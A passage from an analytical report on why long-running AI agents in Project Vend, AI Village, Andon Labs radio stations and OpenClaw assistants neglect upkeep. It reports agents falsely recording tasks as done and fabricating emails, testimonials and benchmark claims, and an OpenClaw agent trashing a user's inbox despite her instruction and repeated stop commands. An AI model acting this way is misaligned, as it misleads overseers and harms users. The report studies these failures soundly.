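Anthropic and Andon Labs kept adjusting the shop, and the business improved. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on the second phase, came out on 18 December. By then the agent ran machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the models were only one of many changes:

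| Change | Anthropic's verdict | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models | Part of the improvement | New instructions and tools came with them |
| Required checks before quoting a price or delivery time | Among the most effective changes | The checks depended on better research tools |
| Customer records, purchase costs shown in the inventory, payment links | Helpful | The models using them were also better |
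| Stricter prompts | Fewer unwise discounts | Customers had grown tired of asking for them |
| A supervising agent | Little help, perhaps harmful | It used the same model as the shopkeeper |
| A separate agent for custom merchandise | Successful, partly because roles were clear | Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made tungsten cubes cheaper to customise |

In the first phase, when a customer requested a new product, the agent tended to quote a low price and an optimistic delivery date straight away. A procedure later required it to look up both before answering. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both became more realistic. Anthropic compares the effect to bureaucracy, in which checklists serve as an organisation's memory.

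The report describes this as "forcing" the agent to follow procedures, but the procedure was an instruction in a prompt, and no software rejected quotes that the agent had not checked. The procedure probably worked well because it tied an easily forgotten check to a customer's request, which the agent could not miss. Many upkeep tasks, such as renewing a login, have no such trigger and need to be scheduled. The agent also received a tool for setting itself reminders, which would suit these tasks, but Anthropic lists it among minor improvements and does not report how often the agent used it or whether it acted on the reminders.

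### The supervising agent

The supervisor, named Seymour Cash, was meant to put pressure on the shopkeeper. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and the shopkeeper had to report to it in a private channel. After the supervisor was introduced, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved.

Anthropic is less impressed with the supervisor and concludes that the shop may have started to make money in spite of it. The supervisor refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Refusing about one request in nine cannot by itself have cut discounts by 80%. The shopkeeper may have asked less often because it needed permission, or stricter prompts and tired customers may explain most of the drop. Some of the leniency also shifted from discounts to refunds, which tripled, and store credits, which doubled.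 Both cost the shop the entire sale.

The supervisor was also unreliable with figures. In one printed message, it gave the quarter's revenue as $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, and the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. The error is small, but checking figures is a large part of a supervisor's job.

At night, the two agents sometimes talked to each other for hours about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, they congratulated themselves on 12 hours and 47 minutes of achievement and on writing 27 notes about it. Stricter prompts eventually stopped this. The supervisor was a poor check on the shopkeeper because both agents ran on the same model and had the same weaknesses.

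The agents were still easy to fool. Both agreed to a contract that fixed the price of onions for delivery in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law prohibits onion futures. The shopkeeper tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. An employee named Mihir had suggested a name for the supervisor, and when a colleague claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for that name, the shopkeeper announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to restore the supervisor to its post.

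Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test both versions of the setup in their newsroom. The newsroom shop went bankrupt after ordering a PlayStation 5 and live fish, according to a Futurism article quoted in *Vending Kiosks and AI by Anthropic Test* (2025). The contrast with the profitable weeks at Anthropic suggests that profit depended partly on who the customers were, since an agent can look much more competent just because people have stopped trying to trick it.

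### A year later

By June 2026, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, claimed that the Anthropic machine ran so well that humans could hardly do much better. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports this from an interview but gives no sales figures or count of interventions. Petersson promotes the idea of businesses run by agents, so his claim needs such figures to support it, though it is consistent with the rising scores in Vending-Bench 2.

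The same article describes a less successful test. About 25 journalists at Fortune asked another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, to get supplies for a conference, and many also tried to trick it. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead and requests for firearms and marijuana, so it resisted its customers much better than the shopkeeper of 2025 had. But it lost track of several orders while handling dozens of requests at once, and it recorded that it had obtained items when it had not. The night before the conference, it ordered everything in a rush, and the goods arrived just in time.

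This is a clearer upkeep failure than anything in the first report on Project Vend. The agent was well able to place an order, but a false note removed its reason to do so. Petersson's explanation is that the agent handles a single task well but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once. If that is right, a vending machine with a stable range of products is a relatively easy test, because few new tasks come up on most days. Lichtenberg does not explain why Vendo placed the orders on the last evening. The approaching date or a person may have prompted it.

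### Four radio stations

Andon Labs also gave four models their own internet radio stations. Each agent started with the same prompt and $20, had full control over its music, programme and finances, and had to find its own sponsors, according to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*. Shimabukuro (2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed, written with the help of ChatGPT and based on two Andon Labs reports from May and July 2026.

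Each agent running a radio station had to keep the broadcast queue filled day and night, buy songs, plan a schedule, look for news, answer messages and later phone calls, and watch its money and audience figures. It was told to develop a personality and make a profit, and to assume the broadcast would go on indefinitely. Unlike a shop, which can still sell other products when one runs out, a station falls silent within minutes if its queue is empty, so both the agent and the people watching it should notice quickly.

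For months the stations had almost no listeners, and their programmes often became repetitive. The station run by OpenAI's GPT stayed fairly restrained. Gemini's was engaging but developed strange recurring themes. Claude's became preoccupied with ethical and political questions and at one point tried to stop broadcasting. Grok's repeatedly fell into low-quality loops and later deteriorated so badly that Andon Labs paused it.

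The agents may have repeated themselves because, without an audience, they received little new text from outside. Their context windows would then have consisted largely of their own earlier broadcasts, which they may have kept imitating, much as Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggested for their runaway agents. But the stations could also search the news, so they were not completely cut off. Comparing the same agent with and without regular outside messages would test this explanation.

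Shimabukuro gives no figures for time off the air. Such figures could be misleading for a station like Grok's anyway, because an agent that repeats itself all day still keeps the queue full, even though the programme is no longer worth hearing. Claude failed differently, by openly trying to give up the task. An operator could detect that by checking for silence, but to detect a loop they would have to listen to the programme or measure how much of it repeats.

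After Andon Labs publicised the stations in mid-May, thousands of listeners arrived. By 7 July the stations had these results:

| Station's model | Listening hours since launch | Revenue | Revenue per listening hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 11,200 | $2,662 | 24 cents |
| Gemini | 9,700 | $1,948 | 20 cents |
| GPT | 4,300 | $586 | 14 cents |
| Grok | 2,400 | $505 | 21 cents |

Claude's total amounts to about nine listeners at a time, so these were still tiny stations. Revenue is also a poor guide to how well an agent ran its station. Grok earned more per listening hour than GPT, although Andon Labs had to pause Grok's station and GPT's was one of the steadier ones. Shimabukuro attributes GPT's weak result partly to how little it engaged with listeners, whereas Claude often acknowledged them individually.

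The audience caused new problems as well as providing money. After someone paid Grok's station one dollar, the agent treated them as a major sponsor and mentioned them 131 times. Listeners persuaded Gemini to switch languages and once to play a Nazi marching song, for which it later apologised. The stations' weak business development was closer to a lapse in upkeep than these incidents were, because it persisted for months. The agents could have written software, bought advertising and emailed possible sponsors, but they mostly bought songs, talked and reacted to messages. They also tended to spend their income quickly on more songs, which change the programme at once, while an email to a sponsor may bring nothing for weeks.

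### Customers who push back and people who repair

The suppliers and buyers in Vending-Bench followed the simulation's rules, and nobody could talk the agent into a discount or new goals. Real customers did this daily. They also helped by pointing out false order statuses and foolish prices, which no simulated buyer in the original Vending-Bench did. Negotiating may therefore be harder for an agent in a real business than in a simulated one, but keeping the business running may be easier because someone complains when the agent forgets something.

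Staff supervised the agents closely. In the second phase of Project Vend, the shopkeeper still had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to check every purchase. At Andon Labs, reviewers stopped an email in which an agent offered to license algorithms from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and staff tried to follow almost every conversation with customers. Anthropic acknowledges that its agents still needed a great deal of human support, including help getting out of awkward situations with customers. Lichtenberg therefore makes an important mistake in describing the original experiment as a business run "with no human input".

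These repairs make it difficult to judge how reliable an agent is at upkeep. If staff catch some of its omissions before they do harm, then

visible failure rate = agent's failure rate × (1 − share of failures that people repair)

Suppose an agent forgets one reorder in ten and staff notice eight out of ten of those gaps. Out of 50 reorders, it forgets five, but only one leads to an empty shelf. Judging by the sales record, the agent would seem 98% reliable when it is actually 90% reliable. Staff could also hide the agent's mistakes without meaning to. Anthropic writes that Andon Labs employees came to restock the shop "periodically". If they came on a fixed schedule, a forgotten request might have made no difference to the shelves.

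Repairs can also hide how a failure would have ended. Andon Labs paused Grok's station, so nobody knows whether the agent would have recovered, as one Gemini agent did in Vending-Bench after hundreds of useless messages. Leaving the station on air would have been a better test, but the broadcasts would have been worse. A dated record of every correction, reminder and unrequested restocking, with the reason for each, would let outsiders estimate what the agent would have done alone. The reports on Project Vend include many anecdotes about such help but don't count how often it happened.

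## The AI Village, where agents work in public for months

The AI Village publishes much of the information about human help that the reports on Project Vend leave out. Viewers can watch its agents live, read their chat and memory files, and see the messages staff send when they intervene. The non-profit AI Digest has run it on weekdays since April 2025, and one agent has kept the same memory since that month.

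### Accounts, hours and goals

The Village started with four agents running for two hours a day. By the time Kozobarich wrote about it in 2026, it had 27 agents running for eight hours a day. They use models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, among others. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that each agent gets its own Linux computer, a Google account with email and a GitHub account for storing code. The agents talk in a group chat, which usually has two rooms, one for the strongest model from each leading developer and one for the rest.

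The agents stop at night and at weekends, so a month in the Village contains much less than a month of running time. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile of the agent that joined in April 2025, lists 2,038 active hours, or about 85 days of continuous running, over 419 Village days.

Most goals last one to three weeks. Staff announce each goal in the chat, and the harness repeats it in every prompt. Past goals include raising money for charity, selling merchandise and reducing global poverty. In July 2026, AI Digest gave each agent its own goal and kept these goals in place until early November.

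AI Digest pays the Village's bills, about $10,000 a month in June 2026, and restarts the agents each working day, so no agent can go bankrupt. The agents' own upkeep consists of smaller chores, such as reading email, using the accounts they have opened, correcting old notes and returning to unfinished work. Binksmith writes that agents often ignore incoming email. Sometimes an agent stops recording in its memory file that it has a Twitter account, and so never tweets again.

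### What happened to one note

Each agent adds to a memory file about every 40 actions. If the file gets too long, the harness prompts the agent to write a shorter version of at least 7,500 characters. Gemini 2.5 Pro has had 10,281 computer sessions, averaging 35 actions each. If every session ended with a new memory entry, the agent has resumed work from its own notes about ten thousand times.

The notes can change meaning when an agent condenses them. In the spring of 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was helping to raise money for charity when it noticed that agents on social networks for AI were talking to themselves in circles. It saved the identifiers of those threads to avoid wasting time posting there. When it later shortened its memory, it turned this practical note into a warning about "context collapse within the simulation", and then treated the threads as a danger to its sanity. Tekofsky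 (2026) reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that staff discovered this only because they went back to the memory file from before the rewrite.

The new note also gave the agent no reason to look at the threads again, so it would have stayed away even if a possible donor had joined one a week later. Tekofsky reports no such missed chance, but an old figure did mislead the same campaign. In *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, an agent's account on a developers' site, gemini-3-1-pro, admitted that it had taken the previous year's total to be $232. It had found this number on a page by one of the agents and had presented $280 as a milestone. The 2025 agents had actually raised about $1,984. The $232 may have been an early total that nobody updated, or the total for one part of the campaign. The correct total had been on AI Digest's public timeline since at least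 November 2025, so one search could have prevented the mistake.

### Why more notes did not help

On 25 May 2026, AI Digest gave the agents a one-day goal of improving their memory. Many agents cut the text that appears in every prompt down to a short list of pointers and moved the rest to GitHub. Claude Opus 4.5 cut its text from about 7,000 words to 500, according to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026). This frees space in the context window, but the agent now has to remember to fetch what it moved.

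During the previous goal, Claude Opus 4.7 had a rule in its memory to look for its own earlier messages before sending feedback to another agent, but it sent duplicate feedback anyway. It concluded that "Rules in memory don't run themselves" and decided to turn such rules into steps that it would take at fixed points. GPT-5.5 went further and wrote a script that blocks a chat message until the agent has filled in a short form about it.

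The script is a good idea, but the agents could not change their harness, so an agent could presumably still post a message without running the script. It had to remember to run the script instead of remembering the rule. Staff had warned in the day's instructions that agents would have to remember to use any outside memory they built. A developer could solve this by making the harness run the script before every message.

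The agents spent much of the day building storage, and by the end a scanner had found at least 118 stored items across ten code repositories. They also had a tool for searching the Village's history. During the fundraiser, GPT-5.4 used it constantly to monitor what was going on, which can take the place of work. Tekofsky compares this to refreshing a mailbox.

Some agents produced enormous amounts of text. During the fundraiser, agents on Claude Opus posted all but 190 of the 187,460 comments on a small blogging platform for AI agents. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026), the summary of the goals that ran from July to November, mentions a job ledger with more than 54,000 entries and an atlas of wellbeing with more than 81,000 "patterns". AI Digest had told the agents to maximise their goals, so some of this volume may be what it asked for. In *TerraLingua*, the harm from writing was measurable,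 because encouraging creativity led agents to neglect food and offspring. The Village has no comparable measure, but an agent that keeps adding entries is not using those actions to check the earlier ones.

### Work left unfinished

In September 2025, the agents had two weeks to run an experiment on human volunteers. They designed a study of how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it, and calculated that they needed 126 responses, but they got 39. Website checks meant to keep bots out had blocked much of their recruiting, so the low number was not entirely their fault. But they also discovered that they had never built the conditions the study was supposed to compare, so even 126 responses would have been useless. Any agent could have noticed the omission by opening the survey and comparing it with the plan.

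The poverty goal, which began in October, failed over a similarly small problem. The agents built a website that helps people find out which benefits they can claim, and they emailed more than 50 charities about it. They spent the last day trying to correct a two-space indentation in a file, could not upload the correction, and missed the deadline.

The agents' emails show how quickly a bad record can grow. Heifer International, a charity, answered with a polite and probably automated rejection. (AI Digest's summary mentions no responses, perhaps because it excludes automatic ones.) According to Kozobarich, the agents recorded the reply as "social proof" that the website was useful and noted that all future emails should include it. By the end, they were writing that Heifer's teams used the website to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. A later session could not have discovered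 the rejection from the memory entry and would have had to open the original email.

Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails during this goal and the next one, most of which contained made-up claims about partners or users. Only dozens got through, because the agents had invented many of the addresses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials from teachers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful emails, according to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*. AI Digest later began requiring approval before agents contact strangers.

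### Claims of completion

A false "done" in a Village agent's memory file leaves later sessions no reason to do the task, as with the orders that Vendo wrongly recorded as obtained. In the summer of 2025, the agents were supposed to design and take a set of benchmark tests. They wrote documentation for two weeks, until staff told them to start testing. Claude Opus 4 then claimed to have completed more than 50 tests, but it had done only a fraction of them, as Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*. AI Digest's own timeline still credited the agent with "50+ benchmarks" in November. A Claude model writes the timeline's summaries, which carry a warning about possible inaccuracies, and it had apparently accepted the agent's claim. The timeline is useful for dates and the general course of events, but it is weak evidence that an agent finished a task.

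Tekofsky's team also looked for deliberate deception in 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning. They found 64 cases, or about 0.06%, in which an agent stated an intention to make something up and then did so. This count excludes false claims that agents made without stating such an intention. OpenAI's o3, for example, filled gaps with plausible placeholder data and then forgot that the data was fake.

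An agent can also be wrong about its own mistakes. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched its blog for a reader's comment that it wanted to answer. When it couldn't find the comment, it announced "FOURTH FALSE COMPLETION DISCOVERED" in the chat. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the comment was on another agent's blog.

### A computer that was not broken

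Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks in the summer of 2025 trying to list a product in its online shop. It kept clicking in the wrong place and recorded each failure as a fault in the system. As these entries accumulated, it increasingly expected the next failed click to be a fault too. It published a plea for help from a "trapped AI", and its reports led other agents to doubt their own computers.

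Other agents made the same kind of mistake. In September 2025, they abandoned a debating tournament to document supposed bugs, 48% of which could not be reproduced. The other 52% may not have been real either, since an agent can repeat the same wrong click. One week in December, staff again had to remind the agents that most of their problems were user error. Gemini 2.5 Pro took two and a half days that week to receive a single file, according to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025).

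By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro believed that an adversary was blocking its network connection. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) describes how staff asked all the other agents to help. The agents persuaded it to run two simple tests before it changed the firewall: fetching a web page and simulating the installation of a program. Both worked, and Gemini 2.5 Pro withdrew its theory. It had documented supposed attacks 58 times in the previous week without running either test.

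This resembles the failed runs in Vending-Bench, where an agent kept writing about a missing delivery and did not check storage again. In the Village case, the false note had kept the agent from working on its assigned goals. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the correction was still in the agent's memory a week later and that the agent had accepted its goals again. But removing the note did not make it better at achieving them. It still misclicked, and it now blamed the failures on bugs instead of an enemy.

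### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Tekofsky's retrospective, from February 2026, describes rapid progress. Early agents lost track of their goals within minutes or hours, while those from the end of 2025 stayed on task for longer and were more truthful. Even these often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks. Later posts and summaries make it possible to extend the comparison:

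| Failure | Agents of 2025 | Agents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning the goal | o3 and GPT-5 worked on spreadsheets for weeks | Not seen in GPT-5.2 by February |
| Giving up in distress | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not seen in Gemini 3 Pro by February |
| Idling | GPT-4o paused itself for 12 hours | Gemini 3.5 Flash needed four reminders in one day |
| False reports | Claude Opus 4 and its benchmark tests | Gemini 3.5 Flash repeatedly made up facts |
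| Piling up records | Planning documents instead of fundraising | Tens of thousands of entries |

The best evidence of progress comes from goals that old and new agents pursued side by side for the same amount of time. In a chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 games and Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 8. When the agents built a digital museum, Opus made 18 exhibits and Sonnet made 8. These figures measure speed, not quality. Sonnet also had months of old notes in its memory, while Opus had just joined, which may explain part of the difference.

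Changes in idling are harder to judge because the Village eventually added an automatic reminder for inactive agents. Kozobarich describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly promising progress and then stopping 80 minutes early, until reminders got it working again. A rise in activity could come from the reminders, better models, or both.

False reports persisted. In the summer of 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash lost a competition for best assistant largely because it kept making things up, according to AI Digest's *Compete to be the best AI Assistant!* (2026). DeepSeek-V3.2, which joined in late 2025, was still fabricating figures during the goals that ran until November 2026. But the agents' response to false reports had improved. Other agents corrected DeepSeek, Claude Opus 5 publicly retracted mathematical results that turned out to be near-misses, and every new agent adopted "cold-run verification",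 which apparently means rerunning work from scratch before trusting it. Some of the remaining failures come from old models, since AI Digest rarely retires an agent.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

AI Digest attributes many failures to the models' character. In its view, OpenAI's agents tend to wander off to side projects, Google's tend to assume the system is broken, and Anthropic's tend to exaggerate their success. But Tekofsky calls the events "existence proofs", meaning that they show a behaviour can occur but not how often it does. Binksmith told Shaastra that the Village is like an ecosystem for an anthropologist to study. AI Digest expects newer models to forget less.

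Each model usually has only one agent, with one memory, so nobody can tell whether a habit comes from the model or from that agent's history. Tekofsky asks, for example, whether a fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro would also come to blame its computer, or whether a few unlucky memory entries in the summer of 2025 started the habit. Agents also affect each other's behavior. When o3 invented a list of 93 email contacts, the other agents believed it existed and wasted more than eight hours.

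The human audience also changed, so the totals from the two fundraisers are a misleading guide to the agents' ability. Until the summer of 2025, anyone could write in the chat, and visitors both helped the agents and distracted them with requests for games and cat videos. In 2026, more capable agents with similar hours raised $510, about a quarter of the first year's total. Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to fewer people watching. The agents also made the mistake of aiming most of their promotion at other AI agents, and a rule against approaching strangers limited what else they could try.

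AI Digest has run a few rough comparisons. Single agents working on some of the same goals did about as well as the whole group. For four months, a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 worked in the Village with a different harness, built on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and staff noticed no major difference in competence between the two copies. This makes it less likely that the Village's own harness is limiting the agents, at least for that model. It is weaker evidence about upkeep, because staff compared general competence and did not count forgotten accounts or outdated notes. Researchers could count these from the public transcripts, but AI Digest advises them on its *AI Village dataset* page to check agents' claims against the screenshots.

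## Personal assistants left switched on

A personal assistant runs around the clock on its owner's computer or a rented server, unlike the AI Village's agents, which stop every night. It often has access to email, files and a shell (a program that runs typed commands). In early 2026 many people built such assistants with OpenClaw, an open-source harness that connects a language model to messaging apps, memory files, tools and a scheduler.

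*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes six OpenClaw agents kept running for a two-week study in February 2026. Each had its own virtual machine with 20 GB of storage, an email account and access to Discord, a group chat service. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers interacted with them, and many tried to trick them into leaking data or harming their owners. Those attacks have little to do with upkeep, but the agents also had trouble with routine work that nobody was trying to sabotage.

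### What wakes an assistant

An OpenClaw agent starts work when someone sends it a message or when a scheduled job comes due, such as a briefing at 7 every morning. By default, the harness also wakes it every 30 minutes for a "heartbeat". The agent then follows a checklist, which it can edit, and deals with anything that needs attention. If nothing does, it returns a fixed code and the owner sees nothing. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by Bau Lab, which ran the study, lists email, calendars and maintenance as uses for heartbeats.

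A heartbeat every half hour gives an agent 672 chances in two weeks to do the tasks on its checklist. But the agents rarely added tasks to the checklist or scheduled jobs unless their owners told them to. Even when instructed to act autonomously, they asked for detailed instructions. The scheduler also failed often until a software upgrade on 10 February, so people manually restarted jobs or told an agent to check its email. Most of the agents' actions began with human intervention, so the study contains much less unattended running than two weeks of constant uptime suggests.

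Running continuously creates maintenance work for the agent, which has to end background processes it no longer needs, keep its files from growing without limit, prune its memory and mark completed tasks as done.

### Answering email

Researchers told one agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept replying to emails it had already answered, because it had no way to tell when an email was dealt with. The researchers took several days to get the instruction right. They first asked the agent to devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually restricted it to unread emails.

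The opposite failure happened to an agent named Ash on the night of 5 February. A researcher complained that Ash kept telling him his emails had arrived empty. Ash looked at a log and wrote that its automatic mail checker had last run at 20:00 UTC, more than ten hours earlier, and that Ash had not noticed. This is Ash's own diagnosis, but it fits the timing. Ash replied about half an hour after the researcher sent a test email dated 06:03 UTC, which is about ten and a half hours after 20:00.

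The mail checker may have stopped because of the faulty scheduler, which Ash did not cause. But at the default interval, Ash should have had about 20 heartbeats in that time. If they were working, a line on its checklist could have exposed the problem at the first one. Ash was able to fix the problem when the researcher pressed it to act. It found another email tool it already had and answered his test message within about 15 minutes. The next morning, in a private channel with the same researcher, Ash had no memory of the conversation.

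### Processes that outlived the request

Early in the study, the owner of an agent named Flux saw it exchanging messages with another agent, apparently without end, and took Flux down in a panic. It turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. The researchers then tried to produce an endless loop on purpose, with four requests that were harmless in themselves:

| Request | Duration of the agents' activity | Left running |
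|---|---|---|
| Check for recently changed files until nothing changes | About 3 minutes | Nothing |
| Write the time into a file and monitor whether it gets out of date | Not given | Two scripts in endless loops |
| Compare notes with another agent | About 6 minutes | Nothing reported |
| Answer each of the other agent's messages with a further question | About an hour | Possibly a job that checks for new messages |

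All the conversations ended without a person stepping in. In the third test, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, then cleared up the confusion. In the fourth, the two agents designed a protocol for working together and eventually stopped the scheduled jobs that kept their exchange running. Flux had also set up a job to check indefinitely for messages from Ash, and it is unclear whether they stopped that job too.

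Conflicting reports of how long the fourth exchange lasted show why logs matter. The first version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reported that it lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, and that the owner intervened after more than a week. The later version by Shapira and colleagues reports that it lasted about one hour and that the agents stopped by themselves. The group has since collected proposed corrections, based on its chat and session logs, on Bau Lab's *Suggestions* page. Accounts that still cite a nine-day conversation are probably repeating the first version's error.

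The two scripts are the stronger evidence of neglected upkeep. Ash started both without a stopping condition, announced "Setup Complete!" and moved on. When a user then asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly warned that they would waste resources and leave processes that would be hard to stop later. But it left both scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

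This difference between conversations and scripts makes sense given how the loop works. Each message in a conversation runs the model again with the repetition visible in its context window, so it has repeated chances to stop. A script runs outside the loop and may never add anything to the context window. To notice it, the agent would have to remember that the script exists or regularly list running processes.

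### Storage, memory and false reports

A researcher asked the agents Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations with her. Each created a file for her that grew with every exchange, and neither told its owner. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each, and the email server stopped working after the tenth. Ten attachments total roughly 100 MB, or half a percent of each agent's 20 GB, so the server probably hit a much smaller limit of its own. Nobody would receive such emails in a normal week. The agents' failure to tell their owners about the files is more worrying than the outage, because an owner who doesn't know a file is growing has no reason to limit it.

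An agent's saved text can outgrow its prompt long before it fills 20 GB of disk. OpenClaw inserts the agent's instructions into every prompt and, in private sessions, its long-term memory file. By default, it truncates any inserted file over 20,000 characters, or roughly 3,500 words. If an agent keeps adding to its memory file without pruning it, part of the file can therefore be missing from the prompt even though the full text is still on disk.

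Bau Lab's *Memory Dashboard* (2026) counts 707 edits to text files by three of the agents over 22 days, or about 11 per agent per day. Only 71 went to the long-term memory files. The rest went to daily logs, task lists and essays, including a 13,000-word analysis of a social network for AI agents that no researcher had requested, according to the dashboard. Shapira and colleagues still found the agents' memory from one session to the next "fairly unreliable".

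The agents sometimes reported tasks as done when they were not. The same researcher asked Ash to delete an email about a made-up password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its email program, asked her to confirm, reset it, and then claimed that the secret was gone. Ash's owner could still see the email in the online mailbox, because the reset had only cut off Ash's access. The owner had to reinstall the program by hand. Ash had asked the wrong person for confirmation, and after the reset it could no longer look in the mailbox to check its claim.

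None of this gives a failure rate. Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures, gave the agents more freedom than OpenClaw recommends, and tested the software at an early stage. Their examples do show that an agent can set up a process, a file or a mail checker and then fail to look after it.

### The inbox that an assistant cleared

The best-known failure of an OpenClaw agent happened to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot of the chat. Together with Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, they give this sequence:

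1. Yue used the agent on a small test inbox, where it worked well.
2. She asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". She gave this instruction only in the chat.
3. The agent began clearing the inbox. A note in one of its commands describes a "nuclear option" of trashing everything from before 15 February that was not on its keep list.
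4. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, and it continued.
5. She ran to the Mac mini on which the agent was running and ended its processes.
6. She asked the agent what had happened. It apologised and saved her instruction as a permanent rule in its memory file.

The screenshot supports steps 3 and 4. The test inbox, the original instruction and the run to the computer are known only from Yue's account, though there is no particular reason to doubt it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) uses the word "reportedly" and lists one press article, which also relies on Yue.

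The extent of the damage is less certain. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* quotes the agent's admission that it had trashed and archived "hundreds of emails", while Verkkouutiset's *Metan johtaja liitti tekoälyagentin sähköpostiinsa*, a Finnish report, says it deleted more than 200. Archiving an email does not delete it, and people can usually recover recently trashed ones, so Yue may have permanently lost far fewer than the headlines imply.

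### Whether compaction was to blame

Yue thinks her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the resulting summary left out her instruction to wait. This is plausible, since the instruction was one short sentence in a context window full of emails. But nobody has published the summary, the one document that could confirm it. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, summarising a TechCrunch article, says only that she "believes" compaction was triggered. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but told a commenter she might have missed something.

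The agent's explanation contradicts hers. According to LatestLY, the agent wrote afterwards that it remembered the rule and had violated it. If that is true, the agent had the rule and did not follow it, so compaction was not the cause. But the agent's answer is weak evidence, because Yue asked about the rule after the deletions. Her question would have put the rule back into the context window, as with the interviews in Smallville. A model that reads a rule and a log of its own violations can easily write that it knew the rule all along.

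According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenClaw tries to prevent this kind of loss by prompting the agent to save important notes before compaction, and this feature is on by default. If it was on for Yue, the agent had a chance to save her instruction and apparently did not. It may have treated the instruction as part of the current task rather than something to keep. The memory file from just before the deletions would show what it saved.

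Compaction cannot explain why the agent kept deleting after Yue told it to stop, because she sent those messages when the deletion was already under way. The harness may have held them until the agent finished its turn, or the model may have read them and carried on. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the single word "stop". If they are right, "STOP OPENCLAW" and her other, longer messages may not have triggered it.

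A second case is even less well documented. Root.cz's *OpenClaw začal mazat inbox ředitelce pro bezpečnost AI v Metě* reports, second-hand, that software engineer Chris Boyd connected OpenClaw to his messaging app and it sent more than 500 messages to him, his wife and random contacts. The article links this to lost instructions too, but gives no evidence.

These incidents did not put companies off such assistants. By September 2026, Yue's own employer was reportedly encouraging staff to use an in-house agent similar to OpenClaw (Pearl, 2026, *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*, citing Wired).

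### Missed actions and lost restrictions

Ash neglected a necessary chore when it left its mail checker broken, and Yue's agent broke a restriction she had given it. Both failures can have the same cause, because the agent receives an instruction once and still has to follow it many steps later. In a small example, another agent warned Mira about a researcher's requests to move files. Mira announced that it would refuse them in future, but Shapira and colleagues found no record of this decision in its memory files.

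Neglected chores and neglected restrictions call for different precautions, though. A timer can bring a chore back into the context window when it is due, but a restriction has to be in force whenever the agent is about to act, and one lapse may be enough to do permanent damage. Making an agent more active can reduce the number of chores it misses but increase the number of restrictions it breaks. Yue had removed instructions to be proactive, whereas the agents in the Northeastern study would have benefited from more initiative in looking after their own processes.

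Software can also enforce a restriction more easily than it can ensure good upkeep. Blocking forbidden actions would not have stopped the residents of Emergence AI's towns from running out of energy, but it would have protected Yue's inbox. If the agent had been able to read her emails but not move or delete them, it would have had to wait for her approval even if compaction had removed her instruction. Saving the rule in the memory file, as the agent did afterwards, is a weaker protection because the model still has to follow it. A separate program could similarly restart Ash's mail checker whenever it stops, but someone has to anticipate that failure and set the program up.

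## Why agents with memory and tools neglect upkeep

In nearly every case so far, the agent neglected something it was able to do. Upkeep can fail because the agent lacks the information it needs, has it but does not act on it, tries and fails, or depends on others who do not act. The table sorts nine cases by these four causes. One case, the cleared inbox, involves a restriction rather than a chore, but the agent still had to follow an instruction over many steps.

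| Case | Upkeep task | Information in each prompt | How it failed | Chance to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini town | Recharge at home | Energy level and death warning, but not the place | Unresolved: did not act, tried and failed, or depended on others | Until energy ran out |
| Mira in the Grok town | Recharge at home | The same | Did not act, or did not know how | Yes, with about 15 credits |
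| *BioBlue* | Keep two numbers near their targets | Both numbers and the reward | Had the information, acted against it | Limited after an overshoot |
| *TerraLingua*, creative version | Find food, have offspring | Energy and remaining lifetime | Had the information, did not act | Until the last agents died |
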